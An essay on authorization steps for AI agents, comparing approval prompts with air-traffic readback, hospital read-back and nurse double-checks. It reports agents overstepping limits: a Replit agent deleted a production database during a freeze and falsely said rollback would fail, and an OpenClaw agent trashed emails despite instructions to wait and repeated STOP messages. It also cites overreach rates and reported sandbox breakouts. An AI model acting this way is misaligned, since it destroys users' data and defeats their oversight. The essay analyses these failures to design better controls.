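# Authorization steps in which people state an AI system's action and permit it together

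## What it means to state an action and permit it in one step

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act as well as write. It can send a message, delete a file, buy a ticket or run a command on a computer. Its user describes a task in ordinary words and leaves the agent to work out the steps. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) observes that this gives the agent a good deal of discretion, because a request such as "fix a piece of code" does not specify how to do it.

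The agent acts by producing a tool call, which asks a program to carry out one concrete operation with specific arguments. Cloudscape Design System's *User authorized actions* (2025), an Amazon Web Services guide for people who design such systems, gives the example of the tool "list_pull_requests", which lists proposed changes to a body of code. Its arguments are the name of the code repository and the word "open". This call only reads data, but a call that deletes a database has the same form. In both cases, an ordinary program receives the call before anything happens, so it can hold the call back.

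An authorization step uses that gap by stopping execution until a person gives permission. In *SemaClaw* (2026), a framework for personal agents, the user can approve, deny or modify the waiting call. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing platform with a setting that lets the agent read logs and edit the user's project files freely but requires confirmation before it submits any workflow. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found such steps in 15 of the 21 production agent systems they examined in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*.

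A pause for permission differs from a pause for information, although the two can look alike on a screen. *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when agents should ask before acting, has separate answers for "explicit permission is missing" and "a required fact is missing". Someone who replies "store B" to the question "which store holds the backups?" has supplied a fact but has not necessarily agreed to a deletion.

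### Clearing old backups

Suppose that a company keeps backups in two stores, A and B, and that an administrator asks an agent to "clear old backups".

Stated intent is an explicit statement of what is to be done, to what object, within what limits and, where given, for what purpose. Authorization is permission for an action from someone entitled to give it. Either can be present without the other. If the agent writes "I will delete everything older than 90 days in both stores" and goes ahead, its intent is clear, but nobody has permitted that particular deletion. The original request gave some permission but did not settle which backups could be deleted. Wang and colleagues make this point about requests like "fix this bug", which are too loose for any later check to decide the borderline cases.

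The agent's login may well allow it to delete every file in both stores, but that doesn't establish what the user asked it to delete. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for.

Now suppose the agent asks "Shall I proceed?" and the administrator clicks "yes". The administrator has given permission, but neither of them has stated an action. If the agent then deletes last week's backups, the log will show an approval, but nobody will be able to tell whether it covered the deletion. More technical prompts can have the same defect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which draws on 290 incident reports, gives the example of a prompt to run a file called "setup.py". The prompt looks routine, but a "yes" permits whatever code the file contains. An "always allow" button,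 one of the options in the Cloudscape guide, saves the user from answering the same request repeatedly, but it permits all future uses of a tool or command and so cannot state each particular action.

Finally, suppose the administrator's instruction is "delete the 2023 backups in store B, nothing else, today". This is a joint statement, an authorization step in which a person states the intended action and permits it in one act. The term is a descriptive label, not an established one. "Clear old backups" also came from the right person, but only the later instruction is specific enough for a program to compare a tool call with it and get a definite answer.

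To make the comparison, the program needs the sentence as a record:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who permits | The administrator responsible for store B |
| Action | Delete |
| Object | Backups dated 2023 in store B |
| Limits | Nothing else |
| Purpose | Free storage space |
| Expiry | Midnight today |

A call runs only if it matches a valid record. A record is valid if the person named in it was entitled to give the permission, it has not expired, and nobody has withdrawn it or already used it up. A call matches if its action is the recorded one, its object falls within the recorded object and it breaks none of the limits. So a call to delete the April 2023 backup in store B runs this afternoon. The same call fails tomorrow because the record will have expired, and a call to delete a January 2024 backup fails because the record doesn't cover that backup. A call to move the 2023 backups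 to cheaper storage also fails because the action is different, even though it might serve the purpose just as well. A program cannot easily check the purpose field, which is mainly useful to the person deciding, or to a colleague who reads the record and knows a reason to keep those backups.

The record has no effect without binding, a technical link that makes a permission valid only for the action that was stated. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and Wang, 2026) explains that without this link, an approval may cover an earlier version of the action than the one that runs. An agent turns a request into a goal, the goal into a plan, the plan into tool calls and the calls into an operation with exact parameters, and the final operation may differ materially from the request. The paper proposes a grant that authorizes only one final, fully specified action, expires, and can be used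 only once. In each of 100 trials on a money transfer, 32 simultaneous attempts were made to use the same grant, and exactly one succeeded.

For the backups, such a strict rule would require either one call that lists every file or a fresh grant for each file, which would be burdensome if there are hundreds. Wu and colleagues also concede that no binding can establish that the recorded intent captured what the person meant, even when the call matches it. In payment systems, the equivalent record is a mandate, which the user signs digitally.

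A person can make the record before or during the work. Most approval prompts appear during it, one action at a time. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, suggests that agents could instead confirm the goal and scope before they start.

### Errors that such a step could catch

Psychologists distinguish errors of execution from errors of planning. In *Categorization of Action Slips*, a study of roughly 1,000 incidents, Norman (1981) defined a slip as "the performance of an action that was not what was intended". Norman excluded errors in choosing the goal, which the literature calls mistakes. *Reducing number entry errors* gives the example of a person filling in an expense claim, who makes a slip by hitting the wrong key when they know the right figure, or a mistake by carefully typing in the figures from the wrong receipts.

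With the backups, an administrator would make a slip by selecting store A when they mean store B. An agent can make a similar error by writing "2024" in the call when its plan has "2023". Binding should stop the agent's error every time, since the call will not match the record. But if the administrator's slip gets into the record, binding will enforce it, so the administrator has to notice it while making the statement.

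Mistakes are even harder to catch. Suppose an administrator states that an AI system will delete the 2023 backups, and permits it, but does not know that the auditors need them. The statement is accurate and the system's call matches it, so the backups are deleted. The step helps only if writing down the object and purpose makes someone reconsider.

Stating the action is more likely to help when the agent has misunderstood the request. The administrator meant "before 2024" by "old", and the agent took it to mean "more than 30 days". Norman used the term "description errors" for slips that come from an ambiguous or incomplete specification of the intention, and a vague instruction to an agent has much the same structure. Course slides from the University of Alberta give an example from aviation. One of the errors before American Airlines Flight 965 crashed into a mountain near Cali, Colombia,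 was entering "R" for the waypoint Rozo, which selected Romeo instead. (The slides list this under mistakes, though it fits Norman's description errors at least as well.) A full statement of the action has to include the missing detail, which gives the person a chance to see that it is wrong.

Overreach is an agent action that goes beyond what the user asked for. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete. The agent returns its suggestions, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a handful of messages. The deleted messages were only promotions, but the user had asked for advice. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) lists this pattern, in which an agent turns a request for information into an action with consequences, as one form of "boundary violation."

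Zhang and colleagues also measured how often agents exceed their authorization. They built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases and ran them with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent programs. They deliberately left the forbidden actions technically possible in the test environment. Agents exceeded their authorization in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, with rates ranging from 10.5% to 26.6% across configurations. The rate was nearly the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) and high (19.1%).

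The finding most relevant to authorization steps is that overreach occurred in 14.0% of the runs in which the agent consulted the user before finishing and in 21.6% of the rest. This is encouraging but only an association, since the runs in which agents chose to ask may have differed in other ways. The user was also a simulation that followed a near-fixed script and refused every proposal outside the assignment, which real people do less reliably.

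Users' complaints suggest that permission that does not bind the agent is a familiar annoyance. Mittal and colleagues collected 6,623 accounts of agent failures from online forums. In 11.5% of them, the agent departed from the expected course, such as an agreed plan; in 7.5%, it acted outside the task; and in 4.2%, it took consequential action without asking. The researchers paraphrased one user's complaint as "I approve the plan, then it quietly does something else." The percentages are shares of complaints and do not measure how often agents fail. When the same researchers surveyed 73 experienced users, the ranking of failures by users' experience was unrelated to the forum ranking.

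### Restating and clicking

Binding deals with errors that arise after the person gives permission. To catch errors already present when the person decides, the step has to make the person notice them, and the form of the answer may affect whether that happens. To click "yes", a person only has to find the button. MIT's *Lecture 7 Safety*, notes for a course on interface design, says that when a confirmation box appears at every deletion, users learn "Delete, then OK" as a single movement and stop reading. Someone who has to restate the action must at least read or recall the object's name, and may then notice if it differs from the one they had in mind. The following sections test this hypothesis against cases.

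A step that combines stating an action and permitting it has to overcome habituation and approval fatigue. Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to something that happens repeatedly without consequence. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes from answering many similar permission requests, which researchers have measured in users of coding agents.

Some older experimental evidence supports this. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, sent online workers to a game site that appeared to require new software. For some, the installation box gave the publisher as "Miicr0s0ft" instead of Microsoft. Among those who saw the false name in an ordinary box, 44 of 87 installed the software and afterwards could not pick out that name from a list. When people had to retype the name before they could install, 8 of 96 did so. Retyping hardly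 put people off when the publisher was genuine, with 50 of 84 installing the software, compared with 64 of 101 who saw the ordinary box.

But 31 of those 96 people still installed the suspicious software, and most of them could identify the false name. Retyping got them to notice the name but not to refuse. A second experiment, with smaller groups, asked for permission to access files. Nobody who had to retype the permission granted the dangerous one without realizing it. But only 7 of 30 granted the harmless one, compared with 47 of 82 who saw the ordinary box, so some of the protection came simply from making it tedious to say yes.

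The third experiment dealt with habituation. People answered the same box repeatedly for five minutes, until a line of text in it changed to an instruction to choose a different answer. Of those who had been retyping the line, 73% complied at once, compared with 14% of those who had only been clicking. Among people who typed nothing but saw a moving highlight and had to wait, 59% complied at once. Much of the gain may therefore come from being made to stop, and restating seems to add less than the difference between 73% and 14% suggests.

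Still, restating may hold up better over time. A year later, in *Harder to Ignore?*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues repeated the experiment with groups that had seen the box only a few times. Among people who only clicked, heavy repetition cut the share who responded to the change to about a third. Repetition did not have this effect with the two designs that forced people to interact with the changing text.

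All of these people were copying words that were already on the screen. The experiments do not cover an administrator who composes "delete the 2023 backups in store B" from memory, which is more demanding, or one who approves a sentence that the agent has written, which is less demanding. The Cloudscape guide recommends a typed confirmation for an irreversible action on a single named resource, with the "Allow" button disabled until the phrase matches. This is close to what Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested.

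Joint statements turn up in settings as different as hospital wards and payment systems, often under other names. Four questions make them comparable:

1. Who composes the statement? It may be the person who permits the action, the agent, or a program that reads the details from the real tool call.
2. Who permits the action, and is that person entitled to?
3. What binds the statement and the permission to the operation that the system executes?
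4. What did anyone measure? A count of errors stopped is worth more than a count of approvals given, and in some cases there is neither.

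## Two agents that were told to wait and acted anyway

In the backups example, the trouble began because nobody had said exactly what to delete. In two widely reported incidents, the user explicitly told an AI agent to change nothing without approval, and the agent deleted data anyway.

### A live database on Replit

On Replit, people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent, which writes and runs the code. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was using Replit to build an application and posting about it on X. The application had a production database, meaning the live one rather than a development copy used for testing.

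Lemkin had put the project under a "code and action freeze", which should have prevented any change to production systems (Fortune, 2025). According to SFist (2025), the agent also had a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) mentions an instruction not to change any code without permission.

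The agent had ignored code freezes before. Lemkin announced the loss in a July 18 post, which Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database* reproduces. He wrote that he had started the previous day excited to get back to Replit "despite it constantly ignoring code freezes". The agent had deleted the production database by the end of that day.

UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides on permission for agents, identifies the command as "npm run db:push". The command applied a destructive migration, a database change that discarded existing data. The lost records covered 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, according to Dhaka Stream. According to the slides, the command could reach live data because a single credential opened both the development and production databases. The freeze was stated only in words, and no person saw the migration before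 it ran.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, would not work. This was false, and he recovered the data himself. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start documentation already described rollback as covering database changes. Lemkin later told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's statements about the database.

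When Lemkin questioned the agent about the deletion, it wrote that it had panicked after some queries came back empty. This explanation may also be unreliable, because a language model generates an account of its own behavior in the same way as any other text, and this one had just been wrong about the rollback. The evidence that a check was missing is much stronger. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and wrote that this "should never be possible".

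### A researcher's inbox

Summer Yue is Director of Alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, where she works to make AI systems do what people intend. In early 2026 she was trying out OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and connects to email, calendars and chat. Fortune (2026) noted that the first task advertised on OpenClaw's website was "Clears your inbox". AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) dates the incident that followed to February 23, the day she posted about it.

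For some weeks, OpenClaw had handled a small test inbox the way Meta's AI alignment director wanted. She then had it look at her real inbox, asking what it would archive or delete and adding "don't action until I tell you to". (Many reports use her later shorthand, "Confirm before acting".) Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* identifies the weak point as her typing this instruction into the main chat.

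A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The chat shares this window with everything the agent reads, including the emails. When the window fills up, OpenClaw replaces older material with a short summary, a step called compaction. Yue's real inbox was big enough to trigger it. By her account, the summary left out her instruction to wait, and the agent carried on with the cleaning.

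Willison (2026), on a programmer's weblog, reproduces Yue's posts and describes her screenshot of the chat. The agent was running mail commands, one of them under the comment "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", with an exception for messages on a keep list. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", then "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and killed its processes. According to the agent's own message in The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails by then.

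OpenClaw had a stop command handled in code, but her messages apparently did not match it. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a later change to the program, shows that the previous documentation listed only single words such as "stop", "abort" and "exit". A message consisting of "stop" alone would probably have ended the run, but "STOP OPENCLAW" went to the model as ordinary text.

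Compaction is the most likely cause, but it isn't certain. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue told another user she had deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files and might have missed one. After the agent deleted her emails, she reminded it that she had told it not to act without approval and asked if it remembered. It answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." That answer is weak evidence against compaction, because her question had just put the rule back in the context window, whether or not it was there during the email deletions.

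### Instructions and gates

Lemkin and Yue had both stated their intent clearly enough for a program to check. Their cases are easier than the backups, where someone has to work out what "old" means. A freeze permits no changes, and an agent that may only suggest deletions has permission to read mail and nothing more. A program would have had to refuse any call that wrote to the production database in Lemkin's case, and any call that archived or trashed a message in Yue's. In both incidents, the calls ran without a program first checking them against the stated intent.

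An instruction is text that the model reads. It makes some tool calls less likely, but if the model produces a forbidden call anyway, the program that receives the call will run it. A gate is a check inside that program that refuses to run a call without a valid permission. It works the same way whether the model has followed the instruction, misread it or lost it in compaction. Yan (2026) uses the inbox incident to make this distinction in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, and adds that human intervention may come too late once an agent is running. Yan's own gate is a proxy, a program between the agent and its tools that applies the user's rules before it forwards each call.

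Both agents also had more access than their instructions implied. The Replit agent could write to production during a freeze. Yue's agent could run commands on her computer and trash her mail, although it only needed to read the mail to suggest deletions.

OpenClaw already has settings, described in its *Exec approvals*, that block all commands, allow only those on a list, ask the user about any command not on the list, or run everything. If a command needs approval and no screen is available to ask on, OpenClaw refuses it by default. But as of November 2026, the default for commands that run directly on the user's machine was to run everything without asking. It is unclear whether that was true of Yue's installation. One undated version of OpenClaw's *Exec tool* states that such commands needed no approval, while another version gives prompting for unlisted commands as the default.

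Even with the gate on, an entry on the list can name a program without restricting its arguments. If Yue had listed her mail program that way, the gate would have allowed both searching and trashing. Asking about every command would have caught the trashing, but it would also have prompted her for every harmless search, which is how approval fatigue starts. For the Replit command, a prompt that showed only "npm run db:push" would have been as uninformative as the one for "setup.py". The UT Austin slides therefore call for showing the person the exact change and tying the approval to it.

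Some of the changes that followed the two incidents rely on code, and others rely on the model. Masad announced three at Replit: automatic separation of development and production databases, improvements to rollback, and a planning-only mode that was still in development. Yue's agent wrote a "hard rule" into its memory file that it must show the plan and get approval before executing. OpenClaw (2026) also added stop phrases in release 2026.2.24, including "stop openclaw" and "do not do that". The release notes do not mention Yue, but OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* now lists all three of her messages.

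| Change | What enforces it | Likely effect on the same incident |
|---|---|---|
| Separate databases (Replit) | Code | Prevents it, if the agent holds only the development credential |
| Better rollback (Replit) | Code | Speeds up recovery |
| Planning-only mode (Replit) | Code, if the mode withholds the tools | Prevents it, if the user has switched the mode on |
| "Hard rule" in the memory file (Yue's agent) | The model | Survives compaction, but the model can still break it |
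| More stop phrases (OpenClaw) | Code | Ends the run at "Do not do that", after some deletions |

None of these remedies is an authorization step. Replit's main remedy was to take access away, which seems better than asking a person to approve each attempt if the agent doesn't need to touch live data. Removing access doesn't help when the user wants the live database changed. Someone then has to state the change and permit it.

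### Whether better models would wait

These failures may have happened partly because the products were immature. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, had described it as unfinished. A more capable model might write a summary that keeps the user's restriction, or notice that a mass deletion doesn't fit a request for suggestions.

The 2026 evidence gives only partial support. In the overreach experiments by Zhang and colleagues, results differed between configurations, which suggests that the choice of model and agent program may well matter, but even the best configuration went too far in about one run in ten. A more direct test would tell the newest models to wait, give them enough material to force compaction, and count how many act anyway.

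There are similar concerns about newer models. In August, Fortune (2026) described a series of incidents involving Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic as frontier models "hacking out of secured environments". Breaking out of a test environment is a different failure from forgetting an instruction, and a handful of incidents can't show how often breakouts happen. But these incidents make it hard to assume that more capable models will stay within limits on their own. They are also a warning that gates give no protection if the agent can get around them.

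There are two further problems with relying on the model, and I think they would remain even if obedience improved a great deal.

Users cannot tell in advance whether an agent will follow an instruction to wait. Yue's agent had behaved well for weeks, which she later said had made her overconfident. Lemkin kept going even though his agent had ignored several freezes. In both cases, the agent's track record was no substitute for knowing whether any program enforced the rule.

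The second is scale. Suppose a model breaks an instruction to wait once in 10,000 actions. If 1,000 people each have an agent that takes 100 actions a day, there will be about ten violations a day. Most would be trivial, but there is no particular reason to expect a model to lose track of the instruction only when the action is trivial.

### What two incidents say about frequency

The incidents show that a clear instruction can fail in ordinary use, but not how often it does. Measuring that would require counting all the sessions in which users told an agent to wait, including the many in which it presumably waited. The count would include Yue's weeks with the test inbox, which became public only because of the incident that followed.

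There is less evidence than the press coverage suggests, because most articles about each incident draw on the same few posts by one user, who had a large audience and a job that made the story newsworthy. The Daily Star mentions another OpenClaw user, Chris Boyd, whose agent sent more than 500 unsolicited messages, but does not report that he had told it to wait.

Incident databases have the same limits and add some errors. The AI Incident Database created its entry on Yue's inbox almost four months after the event, from a single news report. The entry describes an attempt to delete emails, although the agent had reported that hundreds were already trashed or archived. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry with an AI-generated summary, refers to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin got the data back. Counting such entries would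 give a poor estimate of how often agents act without permission. It would be even worse for comparing instructions with gates, because a deletion stopped by a permission prompt rarely becomes news.

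## Checks spoken aloud or confirmed by a second person

Yue could not tell whether her agent still had her instruction to wait. Air traffic controllers have a similar problem with pilots, who may mishear an instruction on a busy radio channel, so they listen to the pilot repeat it. Hospital staff do the same on the telephone. Japanese railway workers and the officers of at least one American submarine routinely say aloud what they see or are about to do. In other procedures, a second person confirms an action before it goes ahead. Researchers have counted errors in some of these checks since the early 1990s.

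### Readback in air traffic control

In an example from *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City Air Route Traffic Control* (Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues, 2017), an air traffic controller says "Aircraft 123, contact Kansas City Center on 125.46", and the pilot reads back "twenty-five forty-six, Aircraft 123". Controllers listen for a mismatch and, if they hear one, repeat the instruction or the part the pilot got wrong. A pilot's mistake in this exchange is called a readback error, and a controller's failure to correct it is called a hearback error.

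When an air traffic controller clears a pilot to climb, the controller names the action and permits it in one transmission. The pilot's readback then gives evidence of what they heard. *SCOPE* (2026), which describes a language-model system for monitoring readbacks, includes a case in which a controller told flight CCA 118 to turn right to heading 330. The pilot read back the heading as "30", which would have turned the aircraft sixty degrees too far, and the flight number as 1118.

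When a pilot replies only "roger", the controller cannot tell what the pilot has accepted, just as with the administrator who clicked "yes" to "Shall I proceed?". In *The Outcome of ATC Message Complexity on Pilot Readback Performance*, Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix (2006) found that American pilots around busy airports gave a full readback to 83% of messages, a bare acknowledgment to 4% and no acknowledgment to another 4%.

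If the readback is right, the controller normally says nothing more. This saves radio time, but a pilot whose error the controller missed hears the same silence as a pilot who read back correctly.

Three sets of recordings give quite different pictures of how well the loop works. *An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1993) used tapes from eight centers that handle traffic between airports. Lennertz and colleagues used more recent recordings from one such center, and Prinzo and colleagues recorded approaches and departures at five of the busiest American facilities.

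| Recordings | Readback errors | Errors that controllers left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Cardosi, 47 hours | 27 in 3,576 clearances (0.8%) | 3 of 27 (11%) |
| Lennertz and colleagues, 10 hours | 9 in 1,169 clearances and instructions (0.8%) | 2 of 9 (22%) |
| Prinzo and colleagues, about 50 hours | 723, in 688 of 11,159 exchanges (6%) | 665 of 723 (92%) |

Much of the 92% comes from how Prinzo and colleagues scored errors. They counted any dropped word, so a pilot who repeated a heading as "eight zero" without the word "heading" made an error. Omissions accounted for 461 of the 723 errors. Controllers corrected only 8 of those omissions, presumably because the meaning was usually clear. The error rate fell to 1.3% under a more liberal rule that allowed partial numbers and some missing words.

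Wrong numbers are more worrying. Pilots substituted one number for another 128 times, and controllers corrected 38 of these errors. The researchers had only the audio, and a controller watching the radar may sometimes have seen that the aircraft was doing the right thing anyway. Still, this correction rate is much lower than Cardosi's, which rests on just 27 errors. Other estimates fall in between. Jameel and Helmke (2023), in *Lessons Learned from the Speech Recognition and Understanding project HAAWAII*, put readback errors at 1–4% and the undetected share at 40–60%.

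Longer instructions lead to more readback errors. In the busy-airport recordings, pilots made errors in about 4% of readbacks when the message covered one topic, such as a heading or an altitude, and in 26% when it covered four. *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity* (Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix, 2009) found a similar pattern in traffic between airports and recommended at most three topics per message. An approval prompt for a tool call with a dozen arguments probably has the same weakness.

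The readback also has to come from the right aircraft. Cardosi found 29 exchanges in which the controller used one call sign and the pilot answered with another, and the speakers cleared up only 39% of these discrepancies. Most were probably slips of the tongue. But in the busy-airport recordings, a pilot in the wrong aircraft accepted an instruction four times. In one case, the pilot had switched to the new radio frequency, so the controller could no longer reach the pilot to correct the mistake.

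Readback let controllers correct 24 errors in Cardosi's recordings, or about one every two hours. Without it, they could not have heard those errors, although some would have come to light in other ways. Few would have led to an accident. Chen, Kopald and colleagues (2017), in *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition*, estimated that about 163,000 hearback errors occur for each resulting runway incursion, in which an aircraft is on a runway without authorization. The estimate is very rough because it combines error rates from the 1990s with six years of incursion data, but it suggests that most missed errors are harmless or that something else catches them.

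A spoken readback doesn't set the aircraft's controls, so a pilot can read back the right frequency and then dial the wrong one. Controllers can also send some instructions as text, and Lennertz and colleagues note that pilots of some aircraft can load these with one or two button presses. This prevents mishearing and much of the misdialing, but the controller can still send the wrong instruction.

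Several groups are building programs to listen for readback errors, and they first have to decide what counts as a mismatch. Chen and colleagues describe a controller at New York's Kennedy airport who told a pilot to turn right onto a taxiway. The pilot's readback left out the turn, and the controller let it pass, possibly because there was no other sensible way to go. A program that required a word-for-word match would raise frequent false alarms. *Towards Proactive Air Traffic Safety with Speech LLMs* (2026) therefore accepts a readback that drops the airline's name from the call sign but repeats the essential number.

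The HAAWAII project's detector caught 81% of the readback errors in real recordings from Icelandic airspace. Such detectors are difficult to train because the errors are so infrequent. According to slides from SESAR, the European air traffic research program, 7.7 hours of transcribed radio traffic yielded only 87 examples, so the developers generated 79,000 artificial ones.

### Read-back on the hospital telephone

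When a laboratory phones a ward with a dangerous result, the nurse writes down the patient's name, the test and the value, reads the note aloud and waits for the caller to confirm it. When a doctor gives a verbal order, the nurse writes down the drug and dose and reads them back. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, began requiring these read-backs in 2003.

The hospital version improves on the radio version in two ways. The nurse reads from the written note, so the check covers both what the nurse heard and the record that colleagues will act on. The caller also has to answer, so silence does not count as agreement.

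In a study published in 2004, Barenfanger and colleagues asked for read-back in 822 telephone calls about laboratory results and detected 29 errors, or 3.5%. Most authorization steps lack this kind of evidence, a count of the errors that the step exposed while someone could still correct them. But orders can go wrong in a way that laboratory results cannot. If the doctor has chosen the wrong drug or has the wrong patient in mind, the nurse can read the order back perfectly and the doctor will confirm it. The risk of ordering for the wrong patient is one reason some electronic ordering systems make the doctor retype the patient's identity.

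### Pointing and calling

A Japanese train driver who comes to a signal points at it and calls out what it shows. Conductors and platform staff do the same with doors, clocks and the edge of the platform. The practice is called *yubisashi kosho*, or pointing and calling. Usually nobody replies. The worker already has permission to act, so the call is a clear statement but not an authorization step. According to an article published by IEEE EMBS, a biomedical engineering society, the practice is meant to sharpen workers' attention when accidents are likely.

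The figures usually quoted in favor of pointing and calling come from a 1994 experiment at Japan's Railway Technical Research Institute: 2.38 errors per 100 actions with no special precaution and 0.38 with both pointing and calling, a reduction of 84%. The IEEE EMBS article supports the 2.38 figure and mentions that other workers only pointed or only called. The 0.38 figure appears mostly in retellings, so it deserves a little more caution.

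Retellings also tend to leave out the task, which was pressing buttons. An error meant pressing the wrong one. This is a fair test of whether pointing and calling prevents slips. It provides little evidence about how many signals drivers would misread without the practice, and even less about mistakes in planning. For example, an administrator who pointed at the screen and said "store B" might well notice that the cursor was on store A, but saying it would not remind them that the auditors need the files.

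Part of the benefit of pointing and speaking may come from the time they take, as with the retyping that Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested.

### "I intend to"

David Marquet took command of the American nuclear submarine USS Santa Fe in 1999. In his book *Turn the Ship Around!*, he recalls a drill in which he suggested "ahead two-thirds" while the boat was running on its backup electric motor. The officer on watch passed on the order, but nothing happened because the motor had no two-thirds setting. When Marquet asked, the officer said he had known this but had given the order anyway because the captain told him to.

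The officer heard the captain's order and read it back correctly, but the order was wrong. A readback checks whether an instruction was heard correctly, but it gives the person repeating the instruction no particular reason to object.

To fix this, Marquet stopped giving most orders. An officer who wanted to dive would say, "Captain, I intend to submerge the ship," and wait for him to reply, "Very well." Officers later learned to add what the captain would otherwise have asked about, such as the depth of the water and whether everyone was below deck. The person carrying out the action now worded the statement, and the captain permitted the action.

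The submarine officer's "I intend to" statement is the spoken practice closest to an AI agent's approval prompt, and it suggests what a good prompt might contain. "I intend to delete the 2023 backups in store B; nobody has opened them for a year, and store A has copies" gives the administrator several claims to check. But the officer had usually verified such claims in person and was accountable for them, while an agent can produce equally convincing reasons without having checked anything, as the Replit agent did when it told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. A captain who hears fifty sound proposals a day may also start saying "Very well" out of habit.

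The evidence for the practice is the testimony of Marquet, who introduced it. He reports that the Santa Fe's inspection results and morale improved greatly, and there is no reason to doubt him. But he changed many other things at the same time, and no trial compared the Santa Fe with similar boats whose officers still took orders in the usual way.

### Double-checking children's medicines

In the procedures described so far, the person giving an instruction and the person receiving it check each other. Hospitals also have a second nurse, who has no other part in the task, confirm that a medicine is right before the patient gets it.

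A second person's check can be independent or primed. Suppose a nurse calculates that a child needs 5 ml of a medicine. In an independent check, a colleague works out the dose from the chart without hearing the nurse's answer, and the two then compare answers. In a primed check, the nurse asks, "Can you check that this is 5 ml?" Having heard the number, the colleague tends to look for confirmation of it.

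In theory, the value of a second nurse's check depends heavily on whether it is independent of the first. If each nurse would miss one error in ten and their lapses are unrelated, together they miss one in a hundred. They still miss one in ten if the second nurse simply goes along with the first, so the hospital pays for a second person without catching more errors.

The largest observational study of the question took place in a children's hospital in Sydney in 2016. Trained observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards as they gave 5,140 doses and recorded how the nurses checked each one. A reviewer who did not know which doses the nurses had double-checked then compared the observations with the patients' charts to find errors.

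Hospital policy required an independent double-check for most medicines and explained the procedure with a flow chart. Of the 3,563 doses that needed an independent double-check, 36 (1.0%) got one, 3,296 (92.5%) got a primed check, and 231 got an incomplete check or none.

The required checks made no detectable difference to the error rate. Observers found 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 per 100 without. These rates are high because any departure from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy counted as an error, so many of the errors would have done little or no harm. After adjustment for differences between nurses, patients and wards, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the uncertainty range ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. With only 231 doses in the comparison group, the study could have missed a modest benefit.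 It also included too few independent checks to assess their effect.

For other medicines, double-checking was optional, and nurses chose to do it for 416 of 1,577 doses. The error rate was 29 per 100 with a double-check and 37 per 100 without, and the adjusted odds of an error were 29% lower with one. Nearly all of these checks were primed too. A nurse who asks for help because something seems doubtful may get a more attentive check than one who asks because the rules require it. If so, approval prompts might also work better when they appear only for a reason. But the nurses chose which doses to double-check, and they double-checked more often when they were not multitasking, so double-checking may not explain all of the difference.

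Each double-check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average. Across the hospital, this came to about 133 nurse-hours a day and cost roughly 2.7 million Australian dollars a year.

In a simulation that randomly assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses to single- or double-checking, 7 of the 21 double-checking pairs spotted the planted errors, compared with 2 of the 22 single-checking pairs. This is probably the best evidence for a second checker, although two-thirds of the double-checking pairs still missed the errors. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports a worse result. Nurses had a chance to catch 29 errors at the double-check, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the two nurses discussed the step that was wrong and did not notice the error.

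*Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* summarizes a systematic review that found too little evidence to conclude that double-checking lowers error rates compared with single-checking. Most of the studies in the review had not established whether the checks were independent.

Double-checks may perform poorly because each nurse relies on the other, a junior nurse defers to a senior one, or a check repeated many times a day becomes a ritual. A cancer center in Singapore dropped its mandatory double-checks after staff came to see them as a "ritualistic chant". Incident reports there fell from between six and eight a year to four, which is mildly reassuring, but staff do not report every error. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of an available second nurse as further possible reasons. According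 to the review, a record of a completed check does not show that anyone performed it independently or with much thought.

### Two people for one face match

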